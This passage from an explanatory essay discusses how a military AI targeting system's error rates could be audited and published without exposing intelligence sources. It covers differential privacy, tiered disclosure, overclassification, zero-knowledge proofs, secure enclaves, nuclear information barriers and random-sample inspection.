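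Neither publication mentioned team D. SDCTools' *Frequency tables*, a guide to protecting published statistics, warns that subtraction can expose a small group in this way. To prevent this, someone needs to keep a register of every figure the force has released, including those in speeches and press releases, and check each new figure against it.

Readers can also work out a classified figure by dividing one published number by another. In 2017, the US military classified the ratio of the Afghan army's actual size to its authorised size. According to SIGAR (2017), the authorised size was unclassified by itself but became classified if it appeared beside the actual size, presumably because readers could then calculate the ratio.

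An opponent can also combine a report with what it already knows. The UK's Government Analysis Function calls it "response knowledge" when a reader knows that a particular person, household or business is in the data. An opposing army has much of this knowledge because it knows where it put its launchers and decoys. If it placed a single decoy in a valley and the report lists one wrong approval there, it can be fairly sure that the decoy worked.

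### Adding noise

Differential privacy mathematically limits what readers can learn about any one item in the data, even if they have other information. A computer adds random noise to a count before it is published, so that the result would look much the same with or without that item. NIST, the US standards agency, notes that the Census Bureau and large technology companies use the method, but a lack of standards makes it harder to use well. Near, Darais and colleagues (2025) wrote *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* to help organisations assess such systems.

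The strength of the protection depends on a setting called *ε* (epsilon). For any two datasets that differ by one item, the probability of a given published result can differ by a factor of at most *e*<sup>*ε*</sup>. With *ε* = 0.5, that factor is 1.65, so an opponent who thought there was a 50% chance that a certain decoy was among the wrong approvals could be at most 62% sure after reading the count.

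A common method draws the noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a peak at zero and falls away equally on both sides. If Δ is the most that the protected item or source could change the count, then 95% of the time the noise is no larger than

(Δ / *ε*) × ln 20.

If the auditor wants to protect one tile, Δ is 1 and the limit is about 6, so the auditor would probably publish a figure between 20 and 32 instead of the true count of 26. Readers who know the method could still estimate roughly how often the reviewers are wrong.

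But intelligence agencies usually need to protect a source, which may have supplied many tiles. If one sensor supplied 40 of the approved tiles, Δ is 40 and the limit rises to about 240. The published count could easily be negative or larger than the number of approvals. The sensor can't have caused more than 26 of these errors, but the noise has to allow for the worst case because adjusting it to the true count would reveal something about that count. Using the smaller amount of noise would leave the sensor unprotected, because for 40 tiles together the factor of 1.65 is raised to the 40th power, which is about 485 million.

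Counting over a longer period helps only if the source's contribution doesn't grow with it. If every week had 26 wrong approvals, a year would have 1,352:

| What the noise protects | Noise in a week's count of 26 | Noise in a year's count of 1,352 |
|---|---:|---:|
| One tile | 6 (23%) | 6 (0.4%) |
| A sensor that supplied 40 tiles in one week only | 240 (9 times the count) | 240 (18%) |
| A sensor that supplies 40 tiles every week | 240 (9 times the count) | About 12,500 (9 times the count) |

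Publishing yearly rather than weekly figures can protect a drone that flew over the area for a week, but it gives no extra protection to a satellite that passes over every day.

The force must also add noise to each count only once and reuse the result. If it published the same week's count in five reports with fresh noise each time, readers could average the figures, and the effective *ε* would rise to 2.5. Differential privacy is probably most useful for detailed tables in which each tile needs protection. For a few overall rates, a range is easier to explain, and a minister can't dismiss an embarrassing figure as noise.

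### Who should see which figures

US intelligence agencies publish yearly surveillance figures, most recently in ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report Regarding National Security Authorities Calendar Year 2025*. A targeting audit could publish similar figures and give more detail to readers who can keep it secret. The table proposes what each group of readers could see for the launcher system. "Legislators" means members of the committees that oversee defence and intelligence.

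| Figure | Public | Legislators | Cleared auditors | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria, definitions and sampling method | In full | In full | In full | Nobody can interpret the rates without them, and they need not identify a source. |
| Recall (54%) and wrong approvals (26 of 242) | Yearly ranges, such as 50–59% and 8–12% | Exact, every three months | Exact, immediately | Overall rates don't show an opponent what to change. |
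| Wrong suggestions that reviewers approved (10%) | Yearly range | Exact | Exact, for each reviewer | This measures the reviewers and reveals little about the sensors. |
| Errors that led to strikes on civilians | Date, place and type of error | A fuller account of the cause | The whole file | People at the scene already know when and where the strike happened. |
| Error rates by region and type of concealment | Withheld | Yes, without naming sensors | Yes | An opponent could exploit them, but legislators need them to press for repairs. |
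| Time from collection to decision | Withheld | In ranges | Exact | It shows how often a launcher needs to move. |
| Tiles, scores and source codes | Withheld | Withheld | Yes | Auditors need them to recheck the results. |

Recall is the hardest of these figures to justify publishing during a war, since an opponent who knows that the system misses almost half its launchers may take more risks with them. The opponent can probably estimate this already from its own losses, but a worried force could delay publishing recall until it replaces the detector. It has less reason to delay publishing the share of approvals that were wrong, because those errors are the most likely to kill civilians.

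Reports of strikes on civilians also need less secrecy than officials often assume. If the Pentagon confirmed that the Minab strike relied on an out-of-date database entry, Iran would learn nothing new about American satellites. Reports should describe errors only in general terms like "out-of-date entry", because saying that an informant was wrong would reveal that there was an informant.

Full disclosure to legislators would not be enough if the public got almost nothing. In 2015, SIGAR could still share the secret Afghan data with Congress, but members who read a classified annex can't quote it in a public debate. John Sopko, who led SIGAR, told a 2017 hearing that the new restrictions kept him from telling Americans publicly how their money was being spent (Federation of American Scientists, 2018).

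### When secrecy hides embarrassment

Officials can also use any of these tools to hide a bad result. Executive Order 13526 forbids US officials from classifying information to conceal lawbreaking, inefficiency or error, or to prevent embarrassment. But the ban depends on motive, which is hard to prove, and an official may honestly believe that an embarrassing figure is also dangerous to release.

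In January 2015 the US military withheld answers to more than a hundred questions about Afghanistan that it had previously answered openly, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The withheld answers included the total that the US had spent on Afghan police salaries and the definitions of "unavailable" and "present for duty". General Campbell, the US commander, argued that adversaries could exploit data on the Afghan forces' readiness, and pointed out that the US classifies its own readiness reports. That is a reasonable argument for withholding readiness data, but it doesn't explain why the definitions should be secret.

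In 2017 the military again classified or restricted dozens of categories of data, including total casualties and the rate at which soldiers were leaving. SIGAR's staff wrote that none of this could threaten the American or Afghan missions, because the figures were national totals and usually one to three months old. They slightly overstated their case, since their own table of withheld data includes an equipment readiness rate for each army corps, which might have shown the Taliban where the army was weakest. But the military was also inconsistent, because it left the readiness of Afghan aircraft unclassified.

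The problem is much wider than Afghanistan. The Information Security Oversight Office's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) refers to "longstanding systemic issues of overclassification". That year, a panel that hears appeals against secrecy examined 33 documents, released 20 in full and 6 in part, and kept 7 secret. People choose which documents to appeal over, and some of these were decades old, so the results don't mean that most secrets are unnecessary. Appeals are slow. The panel decided 14 appeals and closed 44 others without a decision, but it received 34 new ones and had about 1,200 waiting. At that rate, the backlog would take about 50 years to clear.

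The Public Interest Declassification Board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026) says that 17 interview transcripts from the commission that investigated the September 11 attacks are still secret, even though the people who compiled them want them released. An auditor therefore shouldn't write only a secret report and hope that someone will declassify it later.

A useful safeguard is to list what the public version leaves out, so that readers can ask about it. In 2017 the US Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR) published a table showing each type of data it had withheld, the classification level, the official reason and how long the data had previously been public. Inside Defense's *Afghanistan watchdog warns of increased classification of information* reports that SIGAR also published nine questions whose answers it could no longer print.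 When figures on Taliban control of territory were left out of the next report, in January 2018, the defence secretary told Congress that withholding them had been a mistake and that they were now available.

Such a list can reveal secrets. An entry such as "Errors in informants' reports: withheld" would confirm that there were informants. As with the ranges that start at zero, the solution is to make every report look the same. Each should list the same categories of permitted omissions, such as sources' identities, gaps in collection and weaknesses against concealment, whether or not the auditor left anything out under them. Any omitted material that fits no category would have to go back into the public version. For each real omission, officials should give the cleared auditors and legislators a written reason and a release date. Legislators who have the regional error rates can then check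 whether the omissions protect a source or hide team D's results from voters.

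## Can outsiders check an audit they are not allowed to see?

If the force that runs the launcher system publishes a wrong-approval rate of 8–12%, the public has to trust the force and its cleared auditors. Allies, journalists and opposition politicians may have good reasons not to. Cryptographers, chip designers and nuclear inspectors have all worked on ways to check claims about things the checker is not allowed to see. Their methods can establish that a published figure follows from the secret records, which is useful, but most outsiders would like to know more.

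### Sealed records

A cryptographic commitment works like a sealed envelope. The force computes a short code from a record and a random number, then publishes the code. Nobody can work out the record from the code, and the force can't later produce a different record that matches it. The hash trees that protect a log also work as commitments if each record includes a random number, so the force could commit to the entries for all 200,000 tiles by publishing one root a week.

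Opening the envelope would reveal the secret. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this by convincing outsiders that a statement about the sealed data is true without telling them anything else about the data. A total is the easiest case. Suppose an auditor has marked each of the 242 approved tiles as right (0) or wrong (1), and the force wants to prove that 26 are wrong without revealing which:

1. For each tile *i* with mark *x*<sub>i</sub>, the force picks a random number *r*<sub>i</sub> and publishes the code *C*<sub>i</sub> = *g*<sup>*x*<sub>i</sub></sup>*h*<sup>*r*<sub>i</sub></sup>. Here *g* and *h* are fixed public numbers, and every result is the remainder after division by a large prime.
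2. An outsider multiplies the 242 codes together. Multiplying powers adds their exponents, so the product is *g* raised to the total of the marks, times *h* raised to the total of the random numbers.
3. The force announces that the marks add up to 26 and the random numbers to *R*.
4. The outsider calculates *g*<sup>26</sup>*h*<sup>*R*</sup> and checks that it equals the product.

To announce 12 instead of 26 without being caught, the force would need a different *R* that gave the same product, and nobody knows a practical way to find one with today's computers. The random numbers hide the individual marks even from an opponent with unlimited computing power. The force must also prove that every mark is 0 or 1. Otherwise it could enter −14 for one correct tile and bring the total down to 12. With a similar proof, the force can publish only a range, such as 20 to 29, and outsiders can check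 that the total falls within it while the exact count stays secret.

### A design for secret court orders

Frankle, Park and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes*, designed a system of this kind for US court orders that make technology companies hand over users' data. Courts seal many of these orders so that suspects don't find out, and judges often forget to unseal them. Investigators can also abuse the secrecy. In 2016, police arrested a Brooklyn prosecutor accused of forging judges' signatures to eavesdrop on a love interest. The design works as follows:

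1. A judge who approves an order posts a commitment to it on a public ledger that nobody can edit, with the date on which the seal expires.
2. Investigators post a commitment to the request they send to the company, with a proof that it matches a judge's order.
3. The company checks the request against the ledger and hands over the data. It then posts a commitment to what it supplied, with a proof that the order allowed it.
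4. When the seal expires, anyone can ask the court to open its commitment.

An investigator with a forged order could not complete the second step, because no judge's commitment would match the order. If even the link to a particular judge is sensitive, investigators can instead prove that their request matches one of up to 1,000 recent orders.

The courts also publish totals without pooling their records. Each judge splits a count into 12 random-looking numbers that add up to it, and sends one to each of 12 appeal courts. The appeal courts can then compute a national total, and nobody can reconstruct a judge's count without all 12 numbers.

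The computing requirements were modest even with 2018 software. A proof took between a few seconds and a couple of minutes to produce, occupied 287 bytes, and took at most about a third of a second to check. Adding up figures from 1,000 judges took less than 20 seconds. More complicated questions, such as how many judges had issued more than ten orders, took tens of minutes with about 250 judges. These were simulations on one computer with random data, so they don't show how well the system would work in real courts.

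An armed force could keep a similar ledger of targets. The agency that vets a target would take the judge's place, and the planners would post a commitment to each approved target with a proof that somebody had vetted it in the past 90 days. The number of entries would reveal the pace of operations, so the force would have to post the same number every day, adding dummy entries as needed.

Frankle and colleagues suggest using the design for the secret US court that authorises intelligence surveillance, but they do not propose it for targeting. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has funded work on zero-knowledge proofs for military purposes, such as proving that a program has a security flaw without revealing the flaw. No armed force is publicly known to have used a zero-knowledge proof to audit a targeting system.

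### Proving how well a hidden model performs

It is easy to prove that the marks in a log were counted correctly. Proving that a particular detector produced the scores in the log is much harder, because the proof has to cover every multiplication inside the neural network. Such a proof would still be worth having, because it would reveal whether a supplier had quietly replaced the detector with a cheaper one.

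*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) describes zkAudit, a system built for small image classifiers and recommendation software. The model's owner publishes commitments to the training data and the model, with a proof that training on the data produced the model. Outsiders can then request any calculation on the data or the model, and the owner returns the answer with a proof. One audit checked about 1,000 training images for resemblance to a copyright holder's work and cost $108, or roughly ten cents an image. At that price, proving the launcher detector's scores would cost about $300 for a sample of 3,000 tiles and $20,000 for a whole week's tiles. A larger network would cost more.

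Later systems handle much larger models. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to prove a hidden language model's score on text that an auditor chooses. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) surveys other systems, including three in the table below. *Hermes Seal* (2026) comes closest to the launcher system because it deals with object detection, for self-driving cars. It describes a test on five images containing 20 known objects. The software made 16 detections, one of them false, and missed one of the five objects that mattered most for safety. The proof correctly reported a fail.

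| System | What it proves | Time to produce the proof | Time to check it |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| zkAudit (Waiwitlikhit and colleagues) | One training step on one image, for a classifier with about 3.5 million parameters | 48–328 seconds | 0.01 seconds |
| zkLLM (Xia and colleagues) | A 13-billion-parameter model's processing of 2,048 tokens (word fragments) | 803 seconds | Not given |
| DeepProve (Xia and colleagues) | Text from a 124-million-parameter model | 1 minute per 174 tokens | 1–3.7 seconds |
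| Attestable (Xia and colleagues) | Text from a 31-billion-parameter model | 1 second per 53 tokens | Not given |
| zkLLMPoT (Liang and colleagues) | A model's score on 512 tokens | 41–59 seconds (1.1–1.5 billion parameters), 131 seconds (13 billion) | Under 0.5 seconds |
| *Hermes Seal* | Whether detections in five images meet a standard | About 0.2 seconds | 0.04 seconds |

The times come from different hardware and security settings, so comparing them gives only a rough idea of progress. Liang and colleagues also timed the parts of the calculation separately, on synthetic data, and added up the results instead of timing a complete audit. Sealing a model with their method takes about two more minutes per billion parameters, but the owner does this only once for each version.

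Even so, the computation needed for such proofs has fallen quickly. In April 2026, *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) still described them as too computationally demanding to be practical for models with tens of billions of parameters. Attestable's result in the November survey is for a model of that size running on a single graphics processor. Products lag behind the research. In September, *Beyond Training* (2026) examined four vendors and found that none offered such proofs.

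Image detectors are generally much smaller than these language models. *ZKTorch* (2025) describes software that can prove the output of RetinaNet, a standard object detector with 34 million parameters, on 800-by-800-pixel images. The software ran on one server, though one with four terabytes of memory.

A valid proof of accuracy can still be misleading if the model's owner sees the test data before sealing the model. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) show in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* that such an owner can obtain a certificate for 99% accuracy on a model that scores below 30% on new data. To prevent this, the owner seals the model first, the auditor then draws a fresh random test sample, and the owner proves the model's score on that sample. Liang and colleagues use the same order.

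The sample also has to be large. If the auditor draws *n* items and allows a tolerance of *δ*, the chance of a wrong verdict is at most

2*e*<sup>−2*nδ*²</sup>.

With 10,000 items and a tolerance of two percentage points, the chance of a wrong verdict is less than one in 1,000. A model that passes may still have a true error rate up to four points above the agreed limit, because the tolerance counts twice. Testing the launcher detector's recall requires a sample of only real launchers, and collecting 10,000 of them would take 25 weeks even if the auditor could find them all. With one week's 400 launchers and a 5% chance of a wrong verdict, the tolerance grows to about seven points, so a detector that passed a test for 80% recall might have a true recall of only 66%. The formula overstates the uncertainty, but cryptography doesn't make a small sample more informative.

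In the procedure that Liang and colleagues describe, the model's owner receives the test data, so a force that audited its contractor this way would have to hand over secret images and could not reuse them in another test. *Confidential Guardian* (2025) describes a proof that keeps both the model and the test data secret while checking whether the model's confidence is justified (for instance, whether about 70% of tiles scored near 0.7 contain a launcher). But the model's owner supplies that test data, so outsiders need some other reason to believe the test is fair.

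### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, is a part of a computer that even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to look into. It could test the launcher detector without showing the images to the supplier or the detector to the force:

1. The supplier, the force and the auditor agree on a test program, and each keeps a hash of it.
2. The processor loads the program into memory that it encrypts with a key it never reveals.
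3. The processor signs a statement of exactly which program it has loaded, using a key that the manufacturer built in. This step is called remote attestation.
4. Once both sides have checked the statement, the supplier sends the encrypted detector and the force sends encrypted images with their labels.
5. The program runs the test, releases only the agreed figures (such as a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 0.5%), and deletes everything else.

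*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* describes earlier work on "attestable audits", which run AI safety tests in this way so that outsiders can confirm which tests were run on which model. OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, tried a similar arrangement with Anthropic and the UK government's AI Security Institute. The pilot showed that the arrangement can work technically, but it used a small public model and public test questions in place of the real ones, so neither side had to risk a secret.

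Enclaves run at close to normal speed, so for the same money they could test far more tiles than zero-knowledge proofs could. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends zero-knowledge proofs for on-request audits that must rely on cryptography alone, sampling for high volumes, and enclaves where people are willing to trust the hardware.

That trust has often been misplaced. In 2018 an attack called Foreshadow extracted secret keys from Intel's enclaves using software alone. Intel fixed the flaw, but in 2025 researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that reads the traffic between a processor and its memory with equipment costing under $1,000. They extracted keys from recent Intel and AMD server chips and could use them to forge attestations, including for work on Nvidia's AI processors. Chip makers generally say that their enclaves aren't designed to withstand attacks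 by someone with physical access to the machine.

This is a serious limitation for a military audit, because the machine would normally be in the audited force's own secure building. The force could in principle extract the key and sign a false result. Outsiders would have more reason to trust a machine in a room that the force and the auditor guard jointly. The force would also have to limit the number of tests, since someone who ran the same test with and without one image could learn about that image by comparing the results. No armed force is publicly known to have used an enclave to audit a targeting system.

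### Yes-or-no inspection of nuclear warheads

Nuclear inspectors have been working on the same problem for decades. To verify that a country is dismantling warheads, they need to know that a sealed container holds a real one, but detailed radiation measurements would reveal its design. A device called an information barrier takes the measurements and shows the inspectors only a green or red light.

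The two sides first agree on the questions, such as whether the container holds more than a certain mass of plutonium and whether the plutonium is weapons-grade. They then build several identical devices from simple parts. The inspectors pick one at random for the measurement and take others apart to look for hidden switches. Before the inspection, they also check that the device gives the right answer on a known piece of material. The host keeps the device afterwards in case it has stored anything.

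Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a version in 2014 in which the secret never enters the device in readable form. A set of detectors counts the neutrons that pass through the warhead. Suppose a genuine warhead lets 300 neutrons through to one detector and 450 to another. The host secretly preloads the detectors with counts of 700 and 550, so both finish at 1,000, apart from random variation, and the inspectors learn nothing about the warhead's shape. A fake would produce different totals. The host can't adjust the preloaded counts to suit a fake, because the inspectors decide at random which set of detectors goes with which object. Researchers later tested the idea on arrangements of metal cubes.

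Information barriers are the only one of these methods that scientists have demonstrated in military settings. The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on them from 1996 to 2002. American scientists showed one to Russian visitors at Los Alamos in 2000, and Britain and Norway later designed one together. But no treaty has used one to verify warheads. Under the New START treaty, inspectors used radiation detectors only to confirm that objects declared to be non-nuclear were non-nuclear.

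For the launcher system, a sealed computer could hold the detector and 400 test tiles with launchers, and show a green light if the detector found at least 320 of them. The inspectors must not be able to change the threshold freely, because seven yes-or-no answers would narrow recall to a single percentage point. Further questions about launchers under trees or netting would reveal recall for each kind of concealment, which is what the force most wants to hide. The hardware is a bigger obstacle. Inspectors can take apart a radiation counter with a simple processor, but a modern neural-network chip has billions of transistors, and nobody could check them all for a hidden switch.

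### Missing records and wrong labels

All these methods depend on someone supplying honest records and correct labels. Frankle and colleagues accept that technology alone can't ensure that a log matches real events. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) likewise assumes that the sealed data is authentic, and its guarantees don't cover forged data.

A proof can be valid even if the records behind it are incomplete or wrong. In the launcher system, if the force left team D's reviews out of the log, it could still give a valid proof that 12 of 201 approvals were wrong, or 6% instead of 11%. If its experts labelled the fuel lorry as a launcher, the error count would fall by one and every mathematical check would still pass. At Minab, reviewers had repeatedly revalidated the school as a military target, so a proof that the target had passed its reviews could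 have been valid.

In the court design, the parties partly check one another. A company can report investigators whose request differs from the one they logged. If the company and the investigators collude, Frankle and colleagues rely on the judge at a later trial to ask for the ledger entries. A military force and its contractor have much more reason to protect each other, and few strikes come before a judge.

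Random selection by an outsider can narrow the gap if a cleared inspector does the looking:

1. At the end of each week, the force publishes the root of its log, which fixes every record and label.
2. The outsider, who might be a human rights group or an allied parliament, then publishes a random number.
3. A public formula turns that number into a list of tiles.
4. The force gives those records to the inspector, who checks that they match the root and compares the labels with other evidence, such as sharper images.
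5. The inspector publishes the number of discrepancies, or only whether it exceeded an agreed limit.

The outsider never sees a tile, but knows that the force could not choose which ones the inspector saw. If the force had falsely marked 14 of its wrong approvals as correct, an inspector who checked 40 of the 242 approvals would have a 93% chance of finding at least one of the 14. The check is weaker for tiles the detector did not flag. If the force had labelled all 80 launchers there as empty ground, a random sample of 3,000 tiles would miss them all about 30% of the time. Both figures assume that the inspector can recognise a wrong label, which requires independent evidence that may not exist.

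The sample can't include records the force never made, so the inspector also needs the satellite operator's count of the tiles it delivered. The operator could publish its own commitment to that count every week, before it knew what the force would report.

Outsiders still have to trust the inspector, but they have far more of a track record to judge with inspectors than with any of the cryptographic methods. Auditors with security clearances have already checked samples of watchlist records and wiretap applications and published embarrassing results. A force could make the arrangement more credible by having two inspectors check the same sample separately, with one of them chosen by the opposition or an ally.

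People outside the military can also test the target ledger against events they know about. If Airwars has documented 30 strikes that the force acknowledges, Airwars could ask for a proof that each one was entered in the ledger before the attack. This would reveal very little, since the strikes are already public. If all 30 had entries, at most about 10% of strikes like these could be missing, at 95% confidence, but strikes in places that no reporter can reach might be missing far more often.
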